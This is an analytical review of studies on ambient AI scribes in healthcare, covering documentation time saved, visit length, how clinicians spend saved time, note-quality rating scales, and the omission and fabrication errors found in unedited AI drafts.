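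The 1.8-minute saving is also a mean, from a group in which some clinicians spent a very long time on their notes. The volunteers averaged 11.2 minutes per appointment before the pilot, but their median was 7.5, and it fell only to 7.0. In the control group, the median fell from 9.2 to 9.0. Most clinicians will probably save less than 1.8 minutes per appointment.

### Less time, longer notes

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) covers a quality improvement study in which clinicians' median documentation time was modestly lower with AI scribes, but their notes were longer.

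*For the record*, a 2026 review, found the same combination in several studies, along with a fall in the share of the text that clinicians typed themselves. In the studies that Kanaparthy and colleagues reviewed, notes grew by 30 to 50 words in a dermatology pilot and by 542 characters among frequent users in primary care. The added length is not surprising, because clinicians who have to type every sentence leave out what seems unimportant. Software can add sentences without taking anyone's time until somebody has to read them.

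Time in notes measures only the author's work. Suppose a draft saves its author 60 seconds but makes the note long enough that three colleagues each need 20 extra seconds to read it. The log will show a one-minute saving even though the clinic has saved no time overall. Evaluators should therefore record note length along with time.

Notes don't always get longer. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that Preiksaitis and colleagues found shorter notes in their emergency department study. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) randomly assigned 45 primary care clinicians to DAX with a standardized note template or to their usual methods. Among the seven who used DAX most, the median note for a visit about a specific problem became 35% shorter. With only seven people, this could easily be chance (p = 0.38),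 but a template is easy to try.

### Low use dilutes the average

A meta-analysis of 23 studies, cited in *Beyond Time Saved*, pooled 14 results on documentation workload and found a reduction of 0.71 standard deviations. The 16.0 minutes in the JAMA cohort is only about 0.15 of the standard deviation among adopters before they had the scribe. The pooled studies varied widely and were generally of low quality, and "workload" can mean more than minutes, so the pooled figure is a poor basis for a forecast. Examining why the better studies differ is more useful.

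One reason is that they counted different people as having the tool, and that those people used it to very different extents.

| Comparison | Who counts as having the scribe | Use | Change in time on notes (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | Everyone assigned to it | 29.5% of visits | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX | Everyone assigned to it | 33.5% of visits | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
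| Afshar and Baumann | Everyone whose wave had started | Median 71% of notes | −22 min per 8-hour day (−33 to −10) |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Everyone with access | At least half of visits for 32% of adopters | −16 min per 8 scheduled hours (−18 to −14) |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* | Volunteers who used it at least once | 48.3% of visits | −15.9% (−21.2 to −10.4) |

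The Chicago researchers left out clinicians who signed up for the pilot and never used the scribe. At UCLA, such clinicians stayed in the analysis and pulled the average toward zero. Visits without the scribe also dilute an intention-to-treat result. If the scribe makes no difference to those visits, then:

average saving = share of visits with the scribe × saving in each of those visits

Nabla cut the average time per note by 9.5%, or about 26 seconds from four and a half minutes. Physicians used it in 29.5% of visits, so the saving in each of those visits would be about 87 seconds. Dividing by the uptake also widens the confidence interval, to roughly 16 to 157 seconds. If physicians had used Nabla in 70% of visits and saved as much each time, the average saving would have been about 61 seconds per note, or 23%.

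A health system deciding whether to buy licenses should plan on roughly the 26 seconds, because its clinicians will also leave the scribe off in many visits. The 87 seconds is closer to what a physician can expect from switching it on.

Physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla, so dilution can't explain why DAX did worse. Simulations avoid dilution because the scribe runs in every consultation assigned to it, which helps explain their large time savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36.3% of a simulated visit to 11.2%, and the time spent on it fell by 69.1%.

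Within studies, too, clinicians who use a scribe more save more time. In the JAMA cohort, documentation time fell by 27.3 minutes per eight scheduled hours among clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits and by 9.8 minutes among the rest. The second group of 1,232 combines 780 clinicians with measured use below half and 452 whose use was unknown because some vendors couldn't supply the data. Some of those 452 may have been frequent users, so the paper's figure for frequent users, about 32% of adopters, is a minimum. Among clinicians with known use, the share was 43%.

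### Clinicians choose whether and when to use a scribe

Getting light users to use the scribe as much as heavy users might not triple a health system's time saving, despite what these figures suggest, because savings in the Chicago data were not proportional to use. Clinicians in the top quarter, who used the scribe in more than 80% of appointments, cut their median time in notes by 3.7 minutes. The next quarter, who used it in 42% to 80%, cut theirs by about half a minute, when a proportional saving would have been around 2.5 minutes. The median fell by 0.1 minutes in the third quarter, and the lowest quarter had no detectable saving.

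Heavy users probably differ from light users in other ways. Those in Chicago started with longer note times (a median of 10.5 minutes, against 7.8 for the next two quarters of users), so they had more to save. Clinicians who find that the scribe helps them will also keep using it, while those who spend as long correcting drafts as they used to spend typing will stop. Time savings would then be a cause of heavy use as well as a result. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* was saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the tool "Far less time-saving than I had anticipated". Using it in every visit would not save the second physician as much time as the first.

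Clinicians also choose which visits to record. In the emergency department that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, the attending physician decided for each patient whether to use the scribe. Physicians used it more for less severe cases and for patients who didn't need an interpreter, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. Notes for such patients might well have been quicker to write even without AI. A simple comparison of visits with and without the scribe therefore mixes the effect of the tool with that of easier cases and, to a large extent, with the habits of a few frequent users.

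*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of a network of emergency departments, shows that the measured time saving can depend on which notes are compared. Across all notes, clinicians spent 22 fewer seconds actively editing a note when AI had drafted it. But among the 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways, the saving disappeared when each person's AI-assisted notes were compared with their own conventional notes. The AI-assisted notes took a median of 0.17 minutes (about 10 seconds) longer, with an interval from one minute less to about one and a half minutes more. Comparing clinicians with themselves removes differences between fast and slow writers, but it doesn't account for clinicians using AI with easier patients. If clinicians in this network also chose the AI scribe for easier cases, a comparison of similarly difficult cases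 would look worse for the AI.

Randomization prevents clinicians from choosing their group within a trial, but not from choosing whether to enter it. UCLA recruited physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders. The Wisconsin trial required clinicians to be willing to use the technology, have at least 20 patient visits a week and have an Apple mobile device. The comparisons in both trials are fair, but they apply to clinicians who were interested in having a scribe. A hospital that gives every clinician a scribe should expect lower use and probably a smaller average time saving.

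### Starting points and products

AI drafts can save only a little time for clinicians who spend little time on notes. In the JAMA cohort, documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes per eight scheduled hours in primary care, where adopters had started at about three hours, and by 7.0 minutes in surgical specialties, where they had started at about two. The starting point can't fully explain the gap, because the relative savings also differ, at about 15% and 6%. Much of a primary care visit is conversation, which an AI scribe can record, while a surgeon's note may depend more on what she sees and does.

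Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about twice as much documentation time as attending physicians (27.6 versus 13.3 minutes). *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports a larger gap at another US health system, where clinicians in these roles got back 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. After-hours time there fell by "up to" 16.6%, unlike in the JAMA cohort. That figure is the best result, not the average, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Resident physicians in the JAMA cohort saved the most time, 94 minutes, but only 37 of them had adopted a scribe.

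The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes a pilot by Morey and colleagues that compared an AI scribe with human scribes in an emergency department. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A clinic that replaces its human scribes with software may save a lot of money, but its physicians could easily spend more time on notes. Before the Wisconsin trial, 12 of the 66 practitioners had used scribes for at least some of their notes, so that trial compared the AI with typing and, in part, with human help.

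Differences between products seem smaller than differences between users. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 160 clinicians at Duke tried two scribes in random order. They spent 3.19 fewer minutes per day on notes with one scribe than with the other (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 4.87), which is less than 10 seconds per visit over 20 visits. The trial had no group without a scribe, so it can't show how much time either product saved compared with ordinary notes.

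Product rankings also go out of date. Afshar and Baumann note that vendors can update these tools without telling anyone, so a scribe may change between week 2 and week 15 of a trial. Their team checked use and documentation data every two weeks for sudden shifts and found no drift in the software's performance. The UCLA comparison of Nabla and DAX used versions from the end of 2024, so a hospital choosing between the current versions would have to test them again.

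## Does the visit get shorter, and where does the saved time go?

Visits with an AI scribe seem to be slightly shorter at most. In three studies, visits were 6% to 8% shorter, but in two of them the difference could easily have been chance. Clinicians can also use the time they save on notes to talk to the patient, do other EHR work, go home earlier or see more patients.

### One clinic day in minutes

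Suppose a doctor has 24 patients booked in 20-minute slots over eight hours. Each patient takes 12 minutes of conversation and examination, 4 minutes of other EHR work (orders, results and messages) and 6 minutes of note-writing. That is 22 minutes of work for a 20-minute slot, so she writes notes for 48 minutes after the clinic closes.

An AI scribe then cuts each note to 5 minutes, which saves her 24 minutes a day. The clinic doesn't end sooner, because the last patient still arrives at the booked time. Over the day she talks to patients for 10 more minutes and spends 6 more minutes on messages. She uses the other 8 minutes to write notes she would have left for the evening.

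| Minutes in the day | No scribe, 24 patients | Scribe, 24 patients | Scribe, 25 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and examination | 288 | 298 | 300 |
| Other EHR work | 96 | 102 | 100 |
| Notes during clinic | 96 | 80 | 80 |
| Notes after clinic | 48 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 528 | 520 | 525 |

The accounts have to balance:

minutes saved on notes = extra time with patients + extra other work + reduction in the working day

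A clinician who sees 24 patients in a day spends 24 minutes less on notes, but her working day is only 8 minutes shorter. She spends the other 16 minutes on other things during the day, split into 10 minutes and 6 minutes.

The last column shows what happens if the clinic adds a patient. Single minutes scattered between appointments are too short to fit another visit, so the clinic has to shorten every slot to 19.2 minutes. The doctor then sees 25 patients and finishes 3 minutes earlier than she did before she had the scribe. If she uses the scribe in only half of her visits, she finishes 9.5 minutes later than she did before she had it.

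EHR logs can show whether clinicians spent the saved time on other EHR work, but not what they did outside the EHR. In the JAMA cohort, per eight scheduled hours, total EHR time fell by 2.6 minutes less than documentation time, so clinicians spent about that much of the saved time on other EHR work. In the Californian emergency department that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, total EHR time fell by 57 seconds per visit, nearly as much as documentation time.

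The weekly saving depends heavily on how many patients a clinician sees. Kevin Pearlman, who helped lead the University of Chicago study, calculates in UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* that a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and saves two or three minutes on each could get back "multiple hours per week". Over five days, that is 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours. But clinicians in the JAMA cohort averaged about 20 visits per week, so the same saving per patient would come to 40 to 60 minutes a week.

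### The Singapore time-motion study

Tan and colleagues sent observers into the consulting room to see what clinicians did when they weren't typing. The nine clinicians were experienced users of Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built. Each chose one clinic session with the scribe and a similar one without it, no more than two weeks apart. The observers timed 78 consultations with the scribe and 91 without.

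| Per consultation | Without scribe | With scribe | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 5.3 min | 4.5 min | −0.8 min (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Share of time with eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) |
| Consultation duration | 11.5 min | 10.9 min | −0.7 min (−2.6 to +1.1) |
| Full cycle time | 13.7 min | 13.2 min | −0.6 min (−2.6 to +1.4) |

Documentation time fell and eye contact rose, but the length of the consultation and of the full cycle didn't change significantly. Tan and colleagues conclude that clinicians shifted their effort from clerical work to the patient, and that hospitals shouldn't expect scribes to increase the number of patients seen.

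The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The estimated reduction in full cycle time, 0.6 minutes, is most of the 0.8 minutes saved on documentation, but consultations vary so much in length that the study was too small to distinguish it from zero. Judging by the width of the interval, the observers would have needed to time more than 2,000 consultations to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of 0.8 minutes in the cycle. The hospital also left the appointment schedule unchanged, so the clinicians had no opportunity to see more patients.

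The rise in eye contact is clearer, but it was measured as a share of the consultation, and consultations with the scribe were slightly shorter on average. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8.0 minutes of eye contact without the scribe and 8.4 with it, a gain of about 24 seconds. The time doctors spent looking elsewhere, such as at a screen, fell from about 3.5 minutes to 2.5.

Patients seem to notice the difference. The hospital surveyed 39 patients after visits with the scribe, and 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The Australian health service Metro South Health reports that more than 70% of patients in its trial said their clinician spent more time with them and listened more. Such answers aren't a reliable way to estimate visit length, since patients can feel better attended to even when visits don't get longer.

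In the Singapore study, seven of the nine clinicians spent less time on documentation with the scribe, and six had shorter consultations. Several features of the study could have biased the saving in either direction. The clinicians picked which session to use the scribe in. They had practiced for an average of 20.8 years, so they may already have had efficient templates, leaving less time for a scribe to save. They had to wait for each draft, usually for 10 to 30 seconds. Tan and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the notes, so some of the time saved could have come from clinicians reviewing the drafts less carefully.

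### A simulation with much less typing

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a far larger saving in a simulation. Nine primary care physicians in Toronto each held four consultations, two with a scribe and two without, while members of the research team played the patients. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 329 seconds to 100, and from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%. But the whole encounter, including the time to finish the note, fell only from 923 seconds to 861, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

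Much of the missing time is typing that overlapped with the conversation, so removing it doesn't shorten the visit. Without the scribe, physicians typed for 194 seconds while the patient was in the room.

The definition of documentation also inflates the time saved by the scribe. It included typing, handwriting and pasting the draft into the record, but not reading the draft or waiting for it. After the conversation ended, physicians needed 209 seconds to finish with the scribe, compared with 155 without it (p = 0.06). Adding the typing during the visit to all the work after it gives a fairer total of 349 seconds without the scribe and about 210 with it, a reduction of 40% instead of the published 69%.

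These figures also show how a visit can get shorter for the patient but not for the doctor. Subtracting the work after the conversation from the whole encounter leaves a conversation of about 768 seconds without the scribe and 652 with it. The simulated patient could leave almost two minutes earlier, but the physician then stayed at the computer for nearly a minute longer than without the scribe. However, every physician saw the cases in the same order, with the scribe drafting notes for the second and fourth, so the comparison is partly between different patients, and the conversations may have been shorter because of the cases.

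Even the fairer saving of 140 seconds exceeds the 30 to 120 seconds per visit that studies in working clinics usually find. Low use of the scribe lowers the average saving in working clinics but not in a simulation. The Toronto physicians were also slow to document without a scribe, because the test system lacked the text shortcuts that many doctors use to insert standard phrases, and because they had to treat every patient as new, with almost no chart history to reuse. A doctor who normally documents a blood pressure check with a few keystrokes would save much less typing with a scribe.

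The test conditions probably helped too. Nobody interrupted, and physicians had less reason to check the draft carefully because a missed error couldn't harm a real patient. The researchers also left out referrals, billing and prescriptions, which take up part of a real visit and don't get shorter when the note is written faster.

### Results from hospitals

An ambient AI scribe reduced the documentation burden in a before-and-after study across several hospitals, published in September 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026). The study covered staff from several professions and assessed documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients. Because it assessed both time and quality, it could examine whether faster notes were also worse.

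As in any before-and-after study, other changes between the two periods may explain some of the difference. Such changes can affect note quality as well as speed. For instance, staff may write more carefully once they know that someone will score their notes.

Metro South Health's trial of an AI scribe relied partly on staff opinion. Metro South says the scribe saves doctors an average of 59 minutes a day, and 92% of clinicians reported spending less time on administration. But only 56% said the scribe was equal or better at documentation. Evidently, many clinicians felt they were saving time but didn't think the notes were as good.

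The largest reported result on visit length comes from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025) describes a trial of the scribe TORTUS that covered more than 17,000 patient interactions at nine NHS sites. Appointments became 8.2% shorter and direct interaction with the patient rose by 23.5%, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital, which has since adopted the product.

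A visit can get shorter while direct interaction gets longer if the clinician spends much less time on the computer. With the reported changes, a 20-minute appointment with 10 minutes of direct interaction would become an appointment of about 18.4 minutes with 12.4 minutes of interaction. Everything else would shrink from 10 minutes to 6. That is a large reduction, but not implausible for a clinician who used to type throughout the visit.

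The NHS figure is compatible with the Singapore study. An 8.2% reduction in Singapore's 11.5-minute consultations would be about 0.9 minutes, well inside the interval that Tan and colleagues found. They estimated a 6.1% reduction, and encounters in the Toronto simulation were 6.7% shorter. The University of Chicago cohort, however, showed no difference in appointment length. A reduction of a few percent is therefore plausible, but it amounts to about a minute in a typical visit, and a clinic with fixed slots may never notice it.

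### Emergency departments

Emergency departments don't have fixed appointment slots. When a doctor finishes with one patient, another is usually waiting, so if she saves time she can see the next patient sooner. If scribes increase the number of patients seen in any setting, they should do so in emergency departments.

St George's University Hospitals' *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients* reports that a London pilot of TORTUS increased patient capacity by 13.4% per shift. The vendor's *47 minutes back per shift* reports that the pilot covered 4,664 encounters and 24 clinicians over six months. It also reports that the time to first documentation fell from 12 minutes to 6, and that the time from a clinician's assignment to "clinical readiness" fell by 7.5%. The vendor puts the saving at 47 minutes per clinician per shift, enough to see about one extra patient.

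If one extra patient is a 13.4% increase, each clinician had been seeing seven or eight patients per shift, so a saving of 47 minutes is about six minutes per patient. That is roughly six times the net saving in documentation time that Preiksaitis and colleagues measured in California, although the London figure may include more than documentation.

The 13.4% increase in patients is also larger than the 7.5% reduction can explain. A clinician who sees one patient at a time and needs 7.5% less time for each can see about 8% more patients. The scribe may account for the rest by saving further time after the patient was clinically ready, or by helping clinicians look after several patients at once. But clinicians also see more patients per shift when more people arrive, when colleagues are absent or when the cases are simpler. An evaluator would want to compare shifts with similar staffing,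 arrivals and severity before crediting the scribe with the whole increase.

Other emergency departments report benefits without showing that they saw more patients. A pilot in Leeds helped to free up clinician time, according to Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026). *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that clinicians in a network of 14 US emergency departments completed their charts earlier with the scribe, although it found no saving in editing time when it compared the same clinicians with and without the scribe. An earlier note can still help the ward doctor who takes over the patient.

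### Should the saved time go to more appointments?

In the London pilot, an extra patient per shift counts as a benefit, which makes sense where people wait hours for a doctor. Health systems also have to pay for the software, and extra visits bring in money while less evening work doesn't. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed volunteer clinicians at six US health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, they rated it easier to add urgent patients to their schedules and reported less documentation after hours.

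Tan and colleagues, by contrast, want hospitals to treat scribes as a way to improve care, by giving patients more of the clinician's attention, rather than as productivity tools. A commentary on the JAMA cohort, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, argues more narrowly that extra visits aren't the only way to judge the financial benefit. Scribes might also save money by keeping doctors from quitting. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an estimate that burnout costs the US $4.6 billion a year through turnover and reduced hours. Keeping even a few physicians could be worth more than the extra visits. But the trials that found lower burnout scores lasted only a few months, so they provide little evidence about resignations.

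This disagreement is partly about values, such as whether a shorter wait for one patient matters more than an unhurried visit for another, and partly about arithmetic. If the invented doctor saves one minute per visit, adding a 25th patient each day uses up nearly all the time she gained. A health system therefore can't promise her less work in the evening and also fill the saved time with appointments. The JAMA cohort's increase of about half a visit per week is small enough to leave most of the saving intact.

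A Massachusetts program seems to have reduced primary care clinicians' after-hours work, helped them finish notes faster and improved their financial productivity within 50 days, according to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). However, the program combined AI drafts with a virtual scribe, a person who works on the notes remotely. Some of the clinicians' work therefore moved to the scribe, whose hours should be counted when estimating the savings.

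Who controls the saved time may matter as much as the amount. A doctor who controls it can agree to see a child with an earache at 4:40 pm when she is running early, and decline when she is running late. If the clinic has shortened every appointment to fit in a 25th patient, she loses that choice, even on days when the drafts need a lot of correction.

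## How to measure the quality of a note, and what AI drafts get wrong

To find out whether faster notes are worse, researchers either ask clinicians to rate whole notes on a scale or compare notes with recordings of the visits and count the errors. Ratings are simpler to collect, but one dangerous error barely lowers them. Error counts include such errors, but the totals depend heavily on the counting rules. The same set of AI drafts had errors in 28% of notes under one rule and 97% under another.

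### Rating the whole note

The PDQI-9 (Physician Documentation Quality Instrument) is a widely used scale designed for notes that physicians write themselves. A rater gives the note 1 to 5 points on each of nine items, so totals run from 9 to 45.

| Item | The ideal note | Can a rater judge this from the note alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Contains the latest results and recommendations | No, the rater needs the rest of the record |
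| Accurate | Contains nothing incorrect | No, the rater needs a recording |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient | No, the rater needs a recording |
| Useful | Is highly relevant and informative | Mostly |
| Organized | Has a structure that helps the reader follow the patient's course | Yes |
| Comprehensible | Is clear throughout | Yes |
| Succinct | Is brief and doesn't repeat itself | Yes |
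| Synthesized | Shows that the author understands the patient's condition and can plan care | Mostly |
| Internally consistent | Doesn't contradict itself | Yes |

Suppose an AI scribe drafts an otherwise excellent note about an infected cut but leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, so the next doctor to read it could prescribe penicillin. A rater who sees only the note may well give it the full 45 points. A rater who has heard the recording and gives the lowest possible mark for thoroughness would still give it 41, because thoroughness is only one of nine equally weighted items.

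Real notes can also get good ratings despite large gaps. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, recorded 49 visits at US veterans' clinics and compared the transcripts with the notes, which the clinicians had written without scribes. Only 15 of the 49 notes covered the medical issues the patient had brought up. Nearly half contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The same reviewers still gave the notes average ratings of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, 3.7 for thoroughness, and more than 4 on each of the other five items.

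An average score can also hide differences between AI and human notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the vendor of the AI scribe Suki, compared Suki's drafts with notes that physicians wrote from the same 97 recordings. Blinded reviewers gave the physicians' notes 4.25 out of 5 and the AI drafts 4.20. The scores were close because the AI drafts' greater thoroughness largely offset their wordiness. In a separate yes-or-no question, the reviewers marked hallucinations (fabrications) in 31% of the AI drafts and 20% of the physicians' notes.

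Raters often disagree about the same note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, so one rater's score said almost nothing about the other's. Palm and colleagues report high agreement on most items, but they used a statistic called rWG, which can be high even when raters never prefer the same note. On a five-point scale it is:

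rWG = 1 − (variance between the raters ÷ 2)

If one rater gives a note 4 and the other 5, the variance is 0.5 and rWG is 0.75, which is above the study's threshold of 0.7 for high agreement. Two raters who give only 4s and 5s will therefore always seem to agree. An evaluator can limit the effect of this hidden disagreement by having the same blinded raters score the AI and human notes, so that a harsh rater lowers both averages.

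The PDSQI-9, which Afshar's team used in the Wisconsin trial, is a version of the scale for AI summaries. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) explains that its developers dropped "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" as separate items. They added one item on citing sources and another on avoiding stigmatizing language. They tested the scale on summaries of three to five earlier notes, and raters could read the original notes. A visit note is based on a conversation, so raters need the recording to use the scale properly.

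The developers report a reliability of 0.87 out of 1, but that is for the average of several raters' scores. If four or five physicians scored each summary, the reliability of a single physician's scores would be about 0.6. The raters could also agree more easily than they would in a clinic, because the developers had told the AI models to put mistakes in at least half of the summaries. The junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes per rating. At that speed, two raters scoring 400 notes each would need almost 150 hours in total.

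### AI drafts against clinicians' notes at the Veterans Health Administration

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration ran the largest such comparison, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

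The raters used a ten-item version of the PDQI-9 with a maximum of 50 points and a minimum of 10. It leaves out "up-to-date" and adds freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias. Human notes scored higher in all five cases, and epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the scores for three of them:

| Case | Human notes | AI drafts | Difference |
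|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

Across all cases, the AI drafts scored lower on every item. The largest gaps were 1.23 points out of 5 for thoroughness, 1.06 for organization and 1.03 for usefulness (HealthDay, 2026).

The researchers deliberately made some of the recordings difficult. Two visits had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had speakers wearing masks. Noise is the most obvious explanation for the back pain score of 20.3, which is only about 2 points per item. But the study had only one noisy recording, so it can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the case. Clinicians working from the same recording scored 43.8, so it contained enough information for a good note.

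The comparison favored the clinicians in other ways. They had no patients waiting, so their notes were probably better than the ones they write at work. The raters also judged the AI drafts unedited. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, pointed out in Federal Practitioner that the study did not cover drafts edited by a clinician, which are the ones that go into the chart. The results therefore don't show that patients' records get worse when clinicians use AI scribes.

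Contracts with vendors kept the researchers from interpreting results for individual products, so a buyer can't tell whether the best of the 11 scribes wrote notes as good as the clinicians' or whether a few very poor ones lowered the average.

The gap in these three cases is 0.6 to 2.4 points per item, far more than the 0.05 points that Palm and colleagues found on a similar scale. They tested one product and left out recordings whose sound was too poor to transcribe. AI scribes may do about as well as physicians on clear audio and much worse on bad audio, but the different products and raters could also explain why the results differ.

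### Types of error and how serious they are

To count errors, reviewers compare the note with a recording or transcript and record each difference that matters. Most differences belong to one of four types:

| Type | What happened in the visit | What the draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A pregnant patient reported an aspirin allergy | No mention of the allergy |
| Fabrication | Nobody mentioned sleep | Symptoms that affected the patient's sleep |
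| Wrong attribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had a history of cancer | The patient's mother had the cancer |
| Wrong detail | A dose of up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose |

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, found the missing allergy, and Fox and colleagues found the other three errors. Some errors don't fit any type well. For instance, the thumb splint that a clinician suggested and then took back was neither invented nor misheard.

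An error's type is a poor guide to its severity. For example, leaving out an aspirin allergy matters more in a note about chest pain than in one about a wart. Anderson and colleagues graded each error from 0 to 4 on a harm scale adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, where 4 means a risk of death. They counted errors scoring 2 or higher as potentially causing moderate-to-severe harm, which is their equivalent of serious errors.

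Fox and colleagues graded errors as critical, supporting or peripheral. A critical error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. One draft, for example, recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two issued prescriptions. A supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next. Most of the calendar years that scribes invented for vague dates were supporting errors. A peripheral error has no plausible consequence; a hypothetical example is the wrong color for a patient's walking stick. Of 617 graded errors, 476 were critical and only one was peripheral, because earlier steps had removed most of the trivial ones.

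### Why omissions are hard to see

A reader can see that a note is missing a whole section, such as the plan, but not that a fact is missing from within a section. A reader who knows the drug may notice a wrong dose. But if a patient with a sore knee also mentioned blood in his stool and the draft omits it, the note will still look complete and sensible. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can mask omissions.

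Reviewers who look for mistakes in a note can miss omissions, even when they have the transcript. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study in which AI models compared notes with full transcripts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognizing notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Human reviewers can do the same with a checklist of facts for each visit.

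### Five scribes and 14 simulated visits

Anderson and colleagues used such checklists. Two clinical experts listed the key facts of 14 simulated visits, which lasted 13 minutes on average. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the researchers played recordings of the visits to four commercial scribes and one free product, then checked the drafts against the lists.

On average, a draft omitted or distorted 26.3% of the key facts. This came to 16.4 errors per note, of which 3.0 were serious, although the number of serious errors ranged from 0 to 21. The often-quoted figure of 3.0 covers only the serious errors, which were less than a fifth of the total. Omissions made up 76.3% of all errors.

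The free product raised the average considerably. It made 6.2 serious errors per note, while the four commercial products made between 1.4 and 3.0, or 2.2 on average. It also scored lowest on the PDQI-9, with 32.3 out of 45, while the commercial products scored between 35.0 and 39.4. But a buyer who saw only these scores would not guess that the free product got 46% of the key facts wrong or left them out.

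The average PDQI-9 score for all five products was 36. In *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, clinicians' own hospital notes averaged about 35. Because the raters and the kinds of notes differed, this small difference is not evidence that either AI or clinicians write better notes.

Among the 70 drafts, Anderson and colleagues found 13 errors that could cause severe harm or death. Nine involved omissions and five involved medication. The only error with the maximum score concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The clinician had planned to admit the patient at once and start an intravenous antibiotic. In the draft, admission was something to consider, and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

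The five scribes often failed on different facts. Only 35.8% of the key facts were right in all five scribes' notes, and all five failed on just 4.3%. A clinician who has learned one scribe's weak points can't assume that another has the same ones.

The recordings had no background noise, and the phone lay about a foot from the loudspeaker in a quiet room, so drafts made in a busy clinic could contain more errors. As in the Veterans study, nobody had edited the drafts.

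### What "one note in three" means

Fox and colleagues, who work at a company that builds evaluation tools, used AI models instead of human reviewers to find and verify errors. Their method had several steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched each of the 565 drafts 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
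3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining item with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if the note was at all defensible, for example as a paraphrase, a reasonable inference or a normal documentation convention. They also had to reject anything clinically immaterial or uncertain.
4. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which the two disagreed.

Only 618 items survived. Several searches could find the same mistake, so many items were repeats, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. The repeats don't affect the headline finding that 31.3% of drafts had at least one surviving error.

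"One note in three" therefore refers to unedited drafts with an error that a reviewer could not excuse even when trying to. Notes with lesser errors count as clean. The figure also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for recorded mock consultations with UK doctors, 28.3% for simulated US visits and less than 20% for scenarios that the researchers wrote.

Some of these errors would be less likely in a clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and when a name was inaudible or nobody had stated the patient's sex, they often invented the missing detail. One draft named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of drafts with an error falls to 24.8%.

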